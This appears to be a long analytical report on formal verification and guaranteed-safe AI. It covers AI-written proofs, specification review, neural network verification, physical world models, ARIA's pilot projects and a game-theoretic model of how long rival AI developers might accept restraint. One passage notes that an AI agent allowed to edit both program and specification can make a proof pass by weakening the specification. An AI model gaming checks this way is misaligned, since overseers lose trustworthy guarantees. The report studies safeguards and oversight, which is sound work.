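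Long proofs take only a little more computing to check, and any research programme could afford it. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker verified the original proof in 28 minutes. Rubinstein's most thorough check of the short version, with six different checkers, took five hours. Checking does require large computers. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the mathematician who writes the blog Xena ran out of memory trying to compile it and had to borrow a 96-core computer from the company.

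Calendar time, compute and expert hours are better measures of what it took to produce a machine-written proof. For a user deciding whether to rely on the proof, the most useful number is how much text people still have to read.

### Deciding what to prove

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, according to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This was quick because experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The reviewers only had to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement, that the code compiled, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. They could skip nearly all of the 17 million lines.

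Most statements have not had that preparation. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The definition is wrong because whole numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake does little harm, since nobody can prove a false statement. Leaving out part of what needs to be proved is more dangerous, because the weaker statement may well have a valid proof.

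Longer statements are harder to review. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib. An AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Xena reports meeting no one who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Of 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that the code stated it, but a reader who knew only that Lean had checked the code could easily have assumed that it did.

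With software, there is the further problem that the correct statement to prove may not exist until somebody works out what they want. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The request could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or deleting every number that occurs twice, which gives 1, 3, 4. A proof can show that a program does one of these correctly, but, as Lahiri notes, only the user can say which one they meant.

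AI can still help with the review. Lahiri proposes two tests of a specification that can run before anyone has written the program. The specification should accept outputs known to be correct, and it should reject those outputs once they have been altered. The second test caught an error in an AI-written specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". The specification was for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required everything in the output to be in both lists but did not require the output to include every shared element, so a program that always returned an empty list would have passed.

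Lahiri describes another system that generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The tasks were small and self-contained, and Lahiri lists handling real systems, which have changing state and many dependencies, as an open problem. The method also needs a user who can recognise the right answer. A programmer can do this for an operation on a list, but one engineer cannot settle whether a 20-second power cut in a single village counts as a blackout.

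Records from the seL4 project suggest what work will remain once proofs take almost no effort. The first draft of seL4's specification took four person-months for 7,500 lines of code. At that rate, a million lines would take about 44 person-years, less than 2% of the 2,700 person-years for the proof. This understates the work of specification, because the first stage of the proof led to some 300 changes to that draft. Some were made for convenience, and others because an attempted proof had exposed a bug in the design. The proof effort therefore also served as a review by people who knew the kernel well.

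If AI does the proving, those people no longer spend years going through the specification line by line. When a proof fails, somebody still has to decide whether the program or the specification is wrong. An AI agent allowed to change both can make its proof succeed by weakening the specification. For this reason, AI Founders argues that the 26,000 lines people wrote for Signal are the real product. A reviewer reading 100 lines an hour would need more than six weeks to read them once, longer than the agents took to write the proof.

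*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for the verification firm Runtime Verification, also reports that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. The firm sells that kind of expertise, so it has an interest in saying this, but the claim fits the evidence from Lean. Tolmach and Klaus also accept that AI-written formal models are very good at finding bugs, even when nobody has reviewed the specification. AI proofs can therefore make software safer now, but a guarantee also requires someone to review the specification.

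### Proofs about neural networks

A controller that uses a neural network contains very little code to verify. The program only multiplies and adds numbers, and its behaviour depends almost entirely on learned parameters. Nobody designed those parameters, so there are no invariants for a person or a language model to recognise, and the verifier has to calculate what the network can do.

In the most common kind of network, each neuron adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Suppose a network has one input, *x*, between −1 and 1. Its first neuron passes on *x* when *x* is positive, its second passes on −*x* when *x* is negative, and the output is their sum, which never exceeds 1. A quick verifier bounds each neuron separately at 1 and adds the bounds, giving an upper limit of 2 for the output. That limit is valid but too loose to prove that the output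 stays below 1.5.

A more precise verifier considers positive and negative *x* separately. When *x* is positive, the second neuron is off, and when *x* is negative, the first is off, so the output is at most 1 in both cases. Each additional neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could in principle require about 10⁹⁰ cases. Practical tools therefore look for bounds tight enough to settle most cases at once, and split the problem only when necessary.

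In 2017 researchers at Stanford used such a tool on networks of 300 neurons for ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. They proved, for example, that several of the networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft within a certain range is straight ahead and approaching. The networks take only five inputs, such as distance and speed, so engineers could specify a whole region of dangerous situations and prove that a property holds for all of them.

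Kolly and Segerie's figure of about a million neurons by 2022 suggests rapid progress since then, but the property being proved has changed along with the size of the networks. Proofs about the larger networks mostly concern local robustness, meaning that no tiny change to one particular picture will alter the label the network gives it. Such a proof covers infinitely many variations of that picture but does not cover a different picture. The number of neurons a tool can handle is therefore not very informative unless the property is also stated.

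A grid controller needs a guarantee over time, which is harder still to prove, because each decision changes the state of the grid and the next decision depends on that state. If the verifier's bounds on the grid's frequency widen by 10% at every step, they are about 300 times as wide after 60 steps and can no longer rule out a blackout. Most proofs about neural networks in such feedback loops have involved small networks and systems described by a handful of variables. ARIA aimed to reason about controllers with 100 million parameters, well beyond that scale.

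Verifying a large language model requires a formal definition of harm, which Bengio considers essentially impossible to write for domains that involve people. This is a more basic difficulty than the model's size, because a faster verifier would not provide the definition.

The gains in AI-written proofs help only indirectly here. An AI model might invent a better way to compute bounds or design a network that is easier to verify, but it can't extract a safety argument from parameters that don't contain one. Training a second network as a certificate, as Ammann proposes, is one way around this, but a verifier must still prove that the certificate's conditions hold in every state it covers.

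HACMS suggests that it would take less work to leave the network unverified and put it behind a small program that can overrule it. Dalrymple's fast verifier and backup controller would work this way. The overruling program is ordinary software, of a kind that AI can now help verify in weeks. But it also needs a rule for when to step in, and to write that rule, engineers have to know which states the real grid can still be saved from.

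## The work of modelling the physical world

To find out which states a power grid can be saved from, engineers measure how its equipment and customers behave, write a model, and check the model against events they did not use to build it. AI can now speed up the proof that follows, but engineers still have to wait for the data.

Even the toy grid involves such a wait. With five spare units, the controller passes only if a unit drops out with a probability below about 0.137 an hour. Suppose the true probability is 0.1 and each hour is independent of the last. The engineers would need about a week of hourly records to be 95% confident that it is below the limit. They would need more than three months to show that it is below 0.11, because halving the margin of error takes four times as much data. Failures that happen once in decades take far longer to measure, unless operators can pool records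 from many similar machines.

### Dickson's five premises

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that formal verification will not give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term, mostly because of the difficulty of modelling the physical world. Ammann replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), before she became director of Safeguarded AI.

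Dickson's first premise is that people can prove things about symbols but not about physical objects. NASA engineers verified the software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Their proof ruled out certain bugs, but it did not cover the landing or hardware faults such as a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software. Such proofs do not address the other 80%.

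Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, a model might set only an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature, and a proof based on it holds for any temperature below that limit. Specialists call this a sound overapproximation, because the model allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. Her argument is logically right, but somebody still has to establish by measurement that the real temperature stays below 50. She also denies Dickson's suggestion that the aim is a failure rate of zero.

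People disagree about how much of that work existing physics can save. In the discussion under Dickson's essay, Omohundro argued that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary life, and that engineers have formal models grounded in them. Another commenter replied that engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and often rely on measurements because nobody can derive the model from the laws. The second view fits engineering practice better. It implies that putting the laws of physics into a proof assistant would save little, because most of the effort goes into finding out which approximation holds where.

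The second premise is that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating it inside a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Ammann rejects the virus example, but she concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. The premise therefore still holds for any danger that works by persuading people.

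Dickson adds that even a perfect model needs data about the starting state. Google scientists spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann replies that only exact predictions need complete data, and that a limit on each important quantity is often enough. This reply resolves most of Dickson's objection for a power grid, where operators already have many meters, but it helps less where nobody can measure even the limits.

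The fourth premise has held up least well. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not to transform modelling until it was superintelligent, which would be too late. Ammann expected AI modelling assistants, like those in Dalrymple's plan, to arrive soon. AI models can now turn a technical paper into formal mathematics within weeks, so drafting models of the physical world no longer looks like the main obstacle. Dickson's doubts about collecting data still stand.

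His last premise is that someone who receives a valid proof about a machine can't easily tell whether it describes the machine in front of them, so proofs would need continuous physical inspections. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which would reduce the inspections but not eliminate them. This is a modest extra burden for a grid operator that owns its controller, but rival states checking each other's AI systems would find it much harder.

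### Preparing for the worst model in a set

Ammann's defence relies on reasoning about many models at once, as the open agency architecture did. Suppose the engineers can't decide whether a spare unit drops out with probability 0.1 or 0.2. They could give each model a weight and average the results. With a weight of 99% on 0.1 and 1% on 0.2, the chance of a blackout with five units is about 1 in 38,000, and the controller passes. But the result depends on the 1%, which may be a guess. If the engineers guard against the worse model instead, the weights don't matter. The chance is then 1 in 1,024, as calculated earlier, and the controller fails until the operator adds two more units.

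One certificate can cover a range of models. For the earlier range, in which the probability is at most 0.15, the certificate is V(*k*) = (0.15/0.85)^*k*. At 0.15 the average value of V stays the same from one hour to the next, and at any lower probability it falls, so the verifier only needs to check the worst case, 0.15. The proof holds even if the probability changes every hour, as long as it stays within the range.

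The range also has to include the right kinds of failure. All of these models assume that units fail one at a time, so no range of drop-out probabilities accounts for a storm that disables every spare unit at once. If such a storm happens once a century on average, storms alone cause a blackout with a probability of about 1% a year, a hundred times the limit. The models cover storms only if somebody thinks to include them. Engineers could keep adding possibilities until they were sure that the true one was included, but by then there might be no controller that passes.

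Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic pressed this point in a comment on Ammann's reply. He thought it absurd to claim that anyone could build overapproximations that are both sound and tight enough to be useful. He called the agenda "vaporware" and said it needed a demonstration. Another commenter thought it unfair to say this less than a year after the position paper came out. ARIA has since dropped the products for physical industries that could have settled the dispute.

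The backup controller in Dalrymple's plan can make the modelling easier. In a design called black-box simplex, the verifier checks only that the backup could still return the system to safety after the next step or two. The model of how the advanced controller affects the grid then has to be accurate for moments instead of a year. Engineers still have to measure what the backup can recover from.

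### What ARIA's applications teams produced

ARIA's first-phase applications projects are the best evidence of what this work involves. Dalrymple planned them as pilots of 12 to 15 months, some part-time. At the staff costs assumed earlier, the average grant of £540,000 would pay for about three to five person-years. He chose tractable domains, so the projects should have been easier than most.

The pharmaceutical supply-chain team at HASH has published the most. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* reports that during 2025 the team held more than 100 interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies. The team had spoken to at least 35 of them by the end of April, according to Pickering's *AI Adoption in Biopharmaceutical Supply Chains* (2025), so the interviews took much of the year. HASH names two co-leads but doesn't give the team's size.

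The team worked with researchers at Oxford and elsewhere to turn a library of supply-chain processes into mathematical models. One proposed use is an AI system that reroutes a vaccine shipment before it gets too warm. Its world model would include the conditions at each stage of the journey, the alternative routes, how quickly the product degrades and where replacement stock is available. The safety specification would forbid, among other things, delivering a batch that still needs a quality assessment.

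HASH builds such models from Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places when an event occurs. A token might represent a batch of vaccine that moves from a lorry to a warehouse. HASH's Dei Vilkinsons explains in a post for Ink & Switch that an extended version lets each token carry values that change continuously and at random, such as the batch's temperature. The team has released Petrinaut, an open-source library for working with these models.

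Validation had hardly begun by the end of that year. The team generated synthetic data to develop prototypes without companies' confidential records, but HASH says it still needs the real records to validate a solution properly. Access to usable data was the most consistent barrier. Some data never leaves the factory machine that records it, suppliers may refuse to share theirs, and many important decisions depend on knowledge that planners have never written down. HASH deferred tests of feasibility and safety to pilots in 2026. ARIA's programme page says the team has "identified and validated the most promising applications", which seems to refer to the choice of applications, not the accuracy of the models.

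Research on health records shows why success on synthetic data is weak evidence that a model will work on real data. University of Oxford researchers found that several kinds of model worked in a clean simulation but failed on real patient records. Shishir Rao, who supervised the study, explained that "you cannot compute your way to information that was never recorded". A better prover would not have supplied the missing information.

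The grid project ran for 15 months, from February 2025 to May 2026. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* names two professors and a postdoctoral researcher, supported by a software engineering group. PSAL Oxford lists two main outputs: a method for coordinating large numbers of devices such as electric cars, and a demonstration that data centres could help steady the grid's frequency by limiting their processors' power. Both may be useful, but PSAL Oxford does not report a certified controller or a world model that a grid operator has validated.

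Other teams worked on drug manufacturing at AstraZeneca, on business processes (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025), and on clinical trial design, which Lindus Health (2025) is pursuing with an Oxford group. They seem to have published neither staff numbers nor validation results. The first phase therefore shows that a small team can learn a domain and draft models of it in about a year. It is still unknown how long it takes to turn those drafts into a model that an operator would trust.

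### Fifty years of weather models

Weather forecasting gives an idea of how long this work can take. Its equations have been known for over a century, but the first attempt to use them failed. In 1922 Lewis Fry Richardson published a calculation in which air pressure rose by 145 hectopascals in six hours, when it had barely changed. His equations were sound, and the error came mainly from the starting data.

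European governments founded the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts in 1975, and it issued its first operational forecasts in 1979. It now employs several hundred people. If it has averaged 200 staff, a rough assumption, it has used about 10,000 person-years, though not all of them on the model. National weather services and satellite agencies did much more work. This combined work has extended the useful range of forecasts by about one day per decade.

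Since 1992 the centre has also run many slightly different forecasts and checked how often the real weather falls within their spread. This resembles reasoning over a set of models, but it produces tested probabilities rather than a proven worst case. Weather is also chaotic, which makes it harder to predict than most of what happens on a grid.

AI has greatly reduced the effort needed to build some physical models. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a neural network that took about four weeks to train, beat the main physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on most measures. But it had learned from 39 years of global weather records, which the centre had produced by combining observations with its own physical model. AI can evidently replace years of model-building when decades of measurements are already available.

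### A grid controller and an engineered pathogen

An engineer who models a grid can start from software that operators already trust. The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes how operating and planning studies rely on solvers and simulators that enforce physical laws. Under one such law, when a power station fails, the grid's frequency starts to fall at a rate equal to the lost power times the normal frequency, divided by twice the energy stored in the grid's spinning machines. On a 50-hertz grid that stores 120,000 megawatt-seconds, losing 1,000 megawatts makes the frequency start to fall by about 0.21 hertz per second. If the engineers know only that the grid stores at least 100,000 megawatt-seconds, the worst case is 0.25 hertz per second. This uncertainty means the controller has to be slightly more conservative, but it can still work.

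Every power station failure lets engineers test their model of the grid, and such tests are necessary even though the physics is known. In August 1996 a blackout cut off about 7.5 million customers in western North America. When engineers simulated that day's events with their standard model, the grid stayed stable, but on the real grid oscillations had grown until it broke apart. North American rules now generally require owners of large generators to check their models against measurements every ten years.

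The modelling for a grid can therefore be divided into jobs and staffed. ARIA's planned budget of £2.6m to £4.7m per domain would have paid for 13 to 47 person-years, in addition to the decades of work already put into the simulators.

Suppose an AI system designs DNA for a laboratory, and the specification says that nothing it designs may start an epidemic. Ammann proposes that the verifier model how each protein of a virus interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the design if any pair could let the virus enter a cell. This shortcut avoids simulating a human body, so Dickson overstated what a proof would need. It would also reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts.

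The shortcut is still very demanding. Human cells have roughly 2,900 kinds of surface protein. If the test gives a false alarm for 1% of harmless pairs, a single harmless protein will set off about 29 alarms, and the test will reject almost everything. To let half of all harmless proteins through, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 4,000, assuming independent errors. The test must also catch every dangerous pair and cover every way into the cell. Influenza viruses, for example, attach to sugars, so a model that contained only proteins would miss them.

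Nobody can ethically validate a model of how viruses affect people by infecting people with newly designed ones. An attacker would also search for DNA sequences that the model gets wrong, a problem that weather models don't face. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says a safety proof for DNA would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". That is rhetoric, not an estimate, and AI may speed up biology a great deal. But some of the work consists of unsolved scientific problems, so a manager could not simply list the tasks and assign people to them.

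In the comments on Ammann's reply, Omohundro describes a safeguard that would need far fewer resources. A DNA synthesiser would make only sequences that a biosafety board had approved, and a verifier would check each request against the board's list. This needs almost no model of biology, though the hardware has to resist tampering. The safeguard would rely on the board's judgement instead of a proof that a sequence is harmless, and it would not stop anyone with an unprotected machine.

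### The missing estimate for a broad world model

Nobody appears to have published a person-year estimate for a world model broad enough to end the acute risk period. Dalrymple's comparison with the Large Hadron Collider concerned money, and Ammann's reply contains no figure. Dickson writes that experts have spent "on the order of millions of person-hours" on problems such as biological modelling and brain scanning, without coming close to what the proofs would require. A million hours is about 600 person-years, and one weather centre may have used 10,000 person-years, so his figure for past work is probably far too low.

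Broad safety guarantees take a lot of work because, as a commenter on Dickson's essay noted, proving that a program will never harm other systems requires modelling every system it might reach, as well as the program itself.

Ammann would cover many domains by using one workflow to build many narrow applications. At the rate ARIA budgeted, a hundred domains would take 1,300 to 4,700 person-years, which a large international project could supply. But nobody has listed the domains that would be needed, and the rate comes from a plan for industries that ARIA chose because they were well understood, so it can't be used to estimate how much work it would take to model an engineered pathogen.

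## ARIA's model of how long rivals would accept restraint

Nobody has worked out how long it would take to end the acute risk period, but Dalrymple has worked out how long rivals might wait. In an appendix to the 2024 thesis for Safeguarded AI, he modelled two players who could both hold back and asked when one would gain by breaking away. The thesis's figures of 10 and 15 years are part of this model.

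The players could be states or companies. Each chooses once, without knowing what the other will do. A player can either build mainstream AI, with no special restrictions, or take the restricted path and use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. The restricted path lasts until those systems have ended the acute risk period, after which everyone can safely make full use of AI.

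### The price of waiting

A player on the restricted path earns less from AI for a number of years, *T*. Dalrymple calculates the share of AI's total value that the player still gets, α, as

α = α₀(1 − γ^*T*) + γ^*T*

Here α₀ is the share of AI's economic value that the player earns during the restricted years, and γ is the annual discount factor, 1/1.0533, so income a year from now counts for about 5% less than income today. When he wrote the thesis, 5.33% was the US federal funds rate, the interest rate banks charge each other for overnight loans.

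He sets *T* at 10 years and α₀ at 16.9% in the case he calls "Reality after a successful programme". At his discount rate, 59.5% of the present value of all future AI income arises after the tenth year, and the player keeps all of it. The first ten years account for the other 40.5%, of which the player keeps 16.9%, or about 7% of the total. α is therefore about 66%, so the player gives up about a third of the present value of AI income by accepting ten years of restraint.

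### Four payoffs and two stable outcomes

The scale runs from 0, for a catastrophic accident, to 1, for winning the race with mainstream AI and having no accident. Dalrymple then makes these assumptions:

- Mainstream AI causes an accident with probability 50%, and AI on the restricted path with probability 0.6%.
- If both players make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A player who holds back alone wins only 5% of the time.
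- A player who loses to a mainstream rival keeps 10% of the winner's value. One who loses to a restricted rival keeps 99%, because he expects a restricted winner to share the benefits.

If both hold back, each expects 0.66, since the accident risk and the 1% penalty for losing barely reduce α. If one races alone, that player wins 95% of the time and then has an even chance of avoiding an accident, which is worth 0.475. The other 5% of the time, the restrained rival wins and shares, which adds 0.03. The player who held back gets very little, because the rival usually wins and then either causes an accident or leaves the loser with a tenth of what the winner gets. If both race, there is an even chance of an accident, and they average 0.55 if they avoid one.

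| Your choice | Rival takes the restricted path | Rival builds mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted path | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Mutual restraint is stable because a player who races alone sees their payoff drop from 0.66 to 0.51. Mutual racing is also stable, since a player who stops alone drops from 0.28 to 0.08. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.

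In a stag hunt, each player's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice only if a player is at least 57% confident that the rival will too.

### The longest stable restraint

A longer path lowers α, and at some length a player gains by racing alone. Dalrymple plots this limit but gives no formula for it. The formula and limits below were calculated for this report from his parameters.

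Let *p* be the accident risk of mainstream AI. Each player gets 0.989α from mutual restraint. Racing alone gives 0.95(1 − *p*) when the racer wins, plus 0.049α from the cases in which the restrained rival wins. Mutual restraint is therefore stable when

0.989α ≥ 0.95(1 − *p*) + 0.049α, or α ≥ 1.011(1 − *p*)

In other words, the share of AI's value that a player keeps by waiting has to be slightly more than the chance that mainstream AI causes no accident. Solving for *T* gives the longest restraint that stays stable, in years:

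| Accident risk of mainstream AI | Players earn 16.9% meanwhile | Players earn 5% meanwhile | Players earn nothing meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.4 | 14.2 | 13.1 |
| 20% | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| 15% | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The first row explains the targets in the thesis, where Dalrymple hopes for a path shorter than 15 years that yields more than 5% of AI's potential value along the way. A programme that only just met both targets would narrowly fail, because the limit at 5% is 14.2 years. A 15-year path would have to yield about 8.6%.

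The accident risk affects the limit far more than the income does. When players earn 16.9% instead of nothing, the limit rises by about four years at a 50% risk and by less than one year at 20%. The share a player keeps after losing to a mainstream rival doesn't affect the limit, because a player who breaks away from mutual restraint never faces such a rival, but it does affect the trust required. If the loser kept 50% instead of 10%, a player would need only 41% confidence in the rival to hold back for ten years.

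At a 50% risk and 16.9% income, a restricted path lasting 17 to 39 years creates a prisoner's dilemma. Both players would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, but each would gain by abandoning restraint. Beyond 39 years, both would rather race.

### Where the ten years come from

The ten-year figure is an assumption about what a successful programme would achieve. Dalrymple does not derive it from a list of tasks, a staffing plan or how long similar work has taken, so it can't be used as a forecast of when guaranteed-safe AI will end the acute risk period.

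The thesis's chart of the game has two more points, which show what people believe. Dalrymple estimates that people now expect 30 years of research and 3% of AI's value, and at that point both players prefer to race. After a successful programme, he thinks they would expect 13 years and 6%, which is just short enough for mutual restraint to be stable. He cites no survey or other source for either estimate. ARIA's demonstration was meant to move players from the first belief to the second, and it could have helped do that even without shortening the research.

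The accessible version of the thesis puts the ten-year point at 20% of AI's value, while the appendix uses 16.9%. Using 20% would raise the limit only from 17.4 to 18.5 years. But the 13-year point has almost no margin. At 6%, players would have to put the accident risk of mainstream AI at 47% or more, compared with 34% at the ten-year point.

Dalrymple gives a third figure in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*. He says that, after a successful programme, it would be an equilibrium to hold off on full superintelligence for "about 12 years". His median guess is that, if nobody held back, AI would be dangerous but containable for six or seven years. This assumes that effective computing power grows tenfold a year and that the period spans six or seven tenfold increases. Restraint would roughly double the time available if his guess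 is right, but he calls for "radical uncertainty" about such predictions.

### How the restricted path differs from a halt

On the restricted path, developers would still have superhuman AI and would use it to design special-purpose systems, such as a controller for charging batteries or a process for making antibodies. Players would earn money from these systems, and some would reduce the danger from rogue AI by making software secure or detecting new pathogens. In a halt on more capable AI, governments would forbid developers to build the superhuman AI that designs these systems, unless it already existed.

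Dalrymple argues in the Future of Life Institute Podcast that players would not agree to give up all the economic gains, but might agree to restraint if special-purpose AI could cover 15% of the economy. Under his own parameters, income seems less decisive, because mutual restraint would be stable for 13 years at a 50% accident risk even if players earned nothing. A halt that let people keep using existing AI would presumably bring in some income, so restraint would be stable for slightly longer.

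The model applies to a halt only if researchers finish the safety work within *T* years and AI is then almost as safe as at the end of the restricted path, so 13 years is not an estimate of how long a halt could last. If losing access to superhuman AI slowed the researchers down, *T* would rise while the limit stayed the same. A halt that ended with the work unfinished would cost the players years of income and leave the accident risk unchanged.

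### The argument for a 50% accident risk

Dalrymple calls 50% the "minimally confident" estimate, and defends it in a footnote. There are only two outcomes, an accident or no accident, so putting the chance of an accident at 20% could be wrong by as much as 80 percentage points, if an accident is certain, while putting it at 50% can't be wrong by more than 50. That is the smallest possible worst-case error, which he measures using the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

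The mathematics is correct, but it contains no information about AI. The same argument would give a 50% accident risk for the restricted path, which also has two outcomes, yet he sets that risk at 0.6% without explaining why. The exact value of this figure matters less, since raising it to 10% would lower the limit from 17.4 to 14.6 years.

Players act on the risk they believe in, and most published estimates are lower than 50%. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use 15% in a similar model. They base this on surveys, including one of over 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. They note that median forecasts for extinction itself are often around 5%. With Dalrymple's other parameters, players who believe the risk is 15% would accept restraint for three and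 a half years, and those who believe it is 5% would accept less than one year.

Dalrymple's own estimate has moved in the same direction. His 2026 figure for the risk of extinction is 5–8%. Extinction is a narrower event than an accident in the model, but using that figure as the accident risk would give a limit of between 11 and 20 months. The ten-year path would then be far too long for two players who agreed with him.

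### How bad a catastrophe is

The short limits at low risks partly reflect how the model values a catastrophe. Dalrymple measures the restricted path by its share of AI's economic value and gives an accident a value of zero. If players held back for ever and earned nothing from AI, that share, α, would also be zero. The model therefore treats a permanent loss of AI income as exactly as bad as a catastrophe, though few heads of government would agree that a world without advanced AI is as bad as human extinction.

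The 2026 essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, avoids this by giving mutual restraint a value of zero, winning a value of W and doom a value of −D, where W and D are positive. Racing alone is then better than mutual restraint only if the chance of doom is less than W/(W + D). If W and D are equal, the risk has to reach 50% before restraint is stable. The threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

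The same change to Dalrymple's game makes an accident as much worse than a world without AI income as winning is better than it. The limit then rises from 5 to about 12 years at a 20% accident risk, and from 2 to about 5 years at 10%. At 50% there is no limit. This is still a modest view of how bad a catastrophe would be, so the limits in the table are probably too short for a government that takes extinction seriously.

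A commenter on the essay pointed out that the stakes of winning may be higher too. A leader who expects AI to cure ageing might see it as the difference between dying and living "approximately forever", and so be less willing to wait. The essay's author replied that government decision-makers aren't thinking about life extension yet, though heads of AI laboratories may be. If so, a company and its government could disagree about whether to wait even if they agreed on the risk of an accident.

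### The discount rate

With a lower discount rate, players care more about the years after the restraint ends. Dalrymple also tries 1%, a rate that some economists recommend for the distant future. At that rate, ten years of restraint are stable if the accident risk is at least 9%, compared with 34% at his default rate. If the risk is 50%, restraint can be stable for up to 91 years, compared with 17 at the default rate.

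| Discount rate | Limit at 50% accident risk | Limit at 20% | Limit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91 years | 26 years | 12 years |
| 5.33% | 17 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 3 years | 1 year |

The table is again based on players earning 16.9% while they wait. A company whose investors want a 10% annual return would abandon a ten-year path even if it believed that mainstream AI had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. Politicians may be just as impatient. Roussel and colleagues note that a US president's party faces an election every four years and may put its own survival ahead of the country's long-term interest.

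Growth in AI's income, by contrast, would lengthen the limit. The formula assumes that AI earns the same amount every year forever. If its income grew by 3% a year instead, more of the value would lie in the future, and the limit at a 50% risk and the default discount rate would be about 40 years. The 17-year limit therefore depends on a particular discount rate and on the assumption of no growth.

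### Unequal players

The players in Dalrymple's game are identical, unlike the leader and follower in a race. Unequal chances of winning would hardly change his results, though, because a player who loses to a restricted rival keeps 99% of the value, which leaves the follower little reason to gamble.

The limit depends heavily on whether the follower believes that promise. If the loser on the restricted path expected to keep only half of the winner's value, the limit at a 50% risk would fall from 17 years to 10, even with equal chances of winning. Players can also disagree about the danger, in which case the less worried one sets the limit. If one thinks mainstream AI has a 50% accident risk and the other thinks 20%, the second will abandon any path longer than five years.

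Roussel and colleagues model two states, a leader and a follower. Each can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause and put safety first. When the two are level in a winner-takes-all race and there is fairly little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas make a mutual pause stable if the harm from a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times the benefit of winning.

Suppose instead that the leader is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both states choose the same policy. If a catastrophe is between 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, the leader does better to pause even while the follower races, and the follower does better to race. The leader has little to gain from taking risks, but the follower has little chance of winning without taking them. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". It can't occur in Dalrymple's game, because the players are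 identical and always face the same incentives.

Their model can't replace his as a source of durations, because it gives a pause no length and doesn't count the income lost to delay. They conclude that a moratorium could be in states' own interest, though they also say that competition still dominates geopolitics. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

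### Cheating and detection

The players in Dalrymple's model choose once and can't cheat later. In reality, a state could promise restraint and race in secret, so each side needs evidence that the other is keeping its promise. The longer the path, the more confident each side must be of this. With Dalrymple's parameters, the required confidence is 40% for five years, 57% for ten and 83% for fifteen, and at the limit of 17.4 years a player would have to be certain. A treaty close to that limit would collapse at the first serious suspicion of cheating. Dalrymple recognises the problem on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, where he says restraint depends on solving the "assurance dilemma" of knowing whether others are following the same path.

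*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, a US research organisation, models two equal countries that can either develop AGI at a baseline speed or accelerate and take less care. Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first but imposes an expected cost on both. Mutual restraint is stable if that cost exceeds what a country gains by accelerating alone. If first place is worth 1 and second place 0.1, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 95%, the gain is 0.45 × 0.9, or about 0.4. Even when the cost is higher than that, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too.

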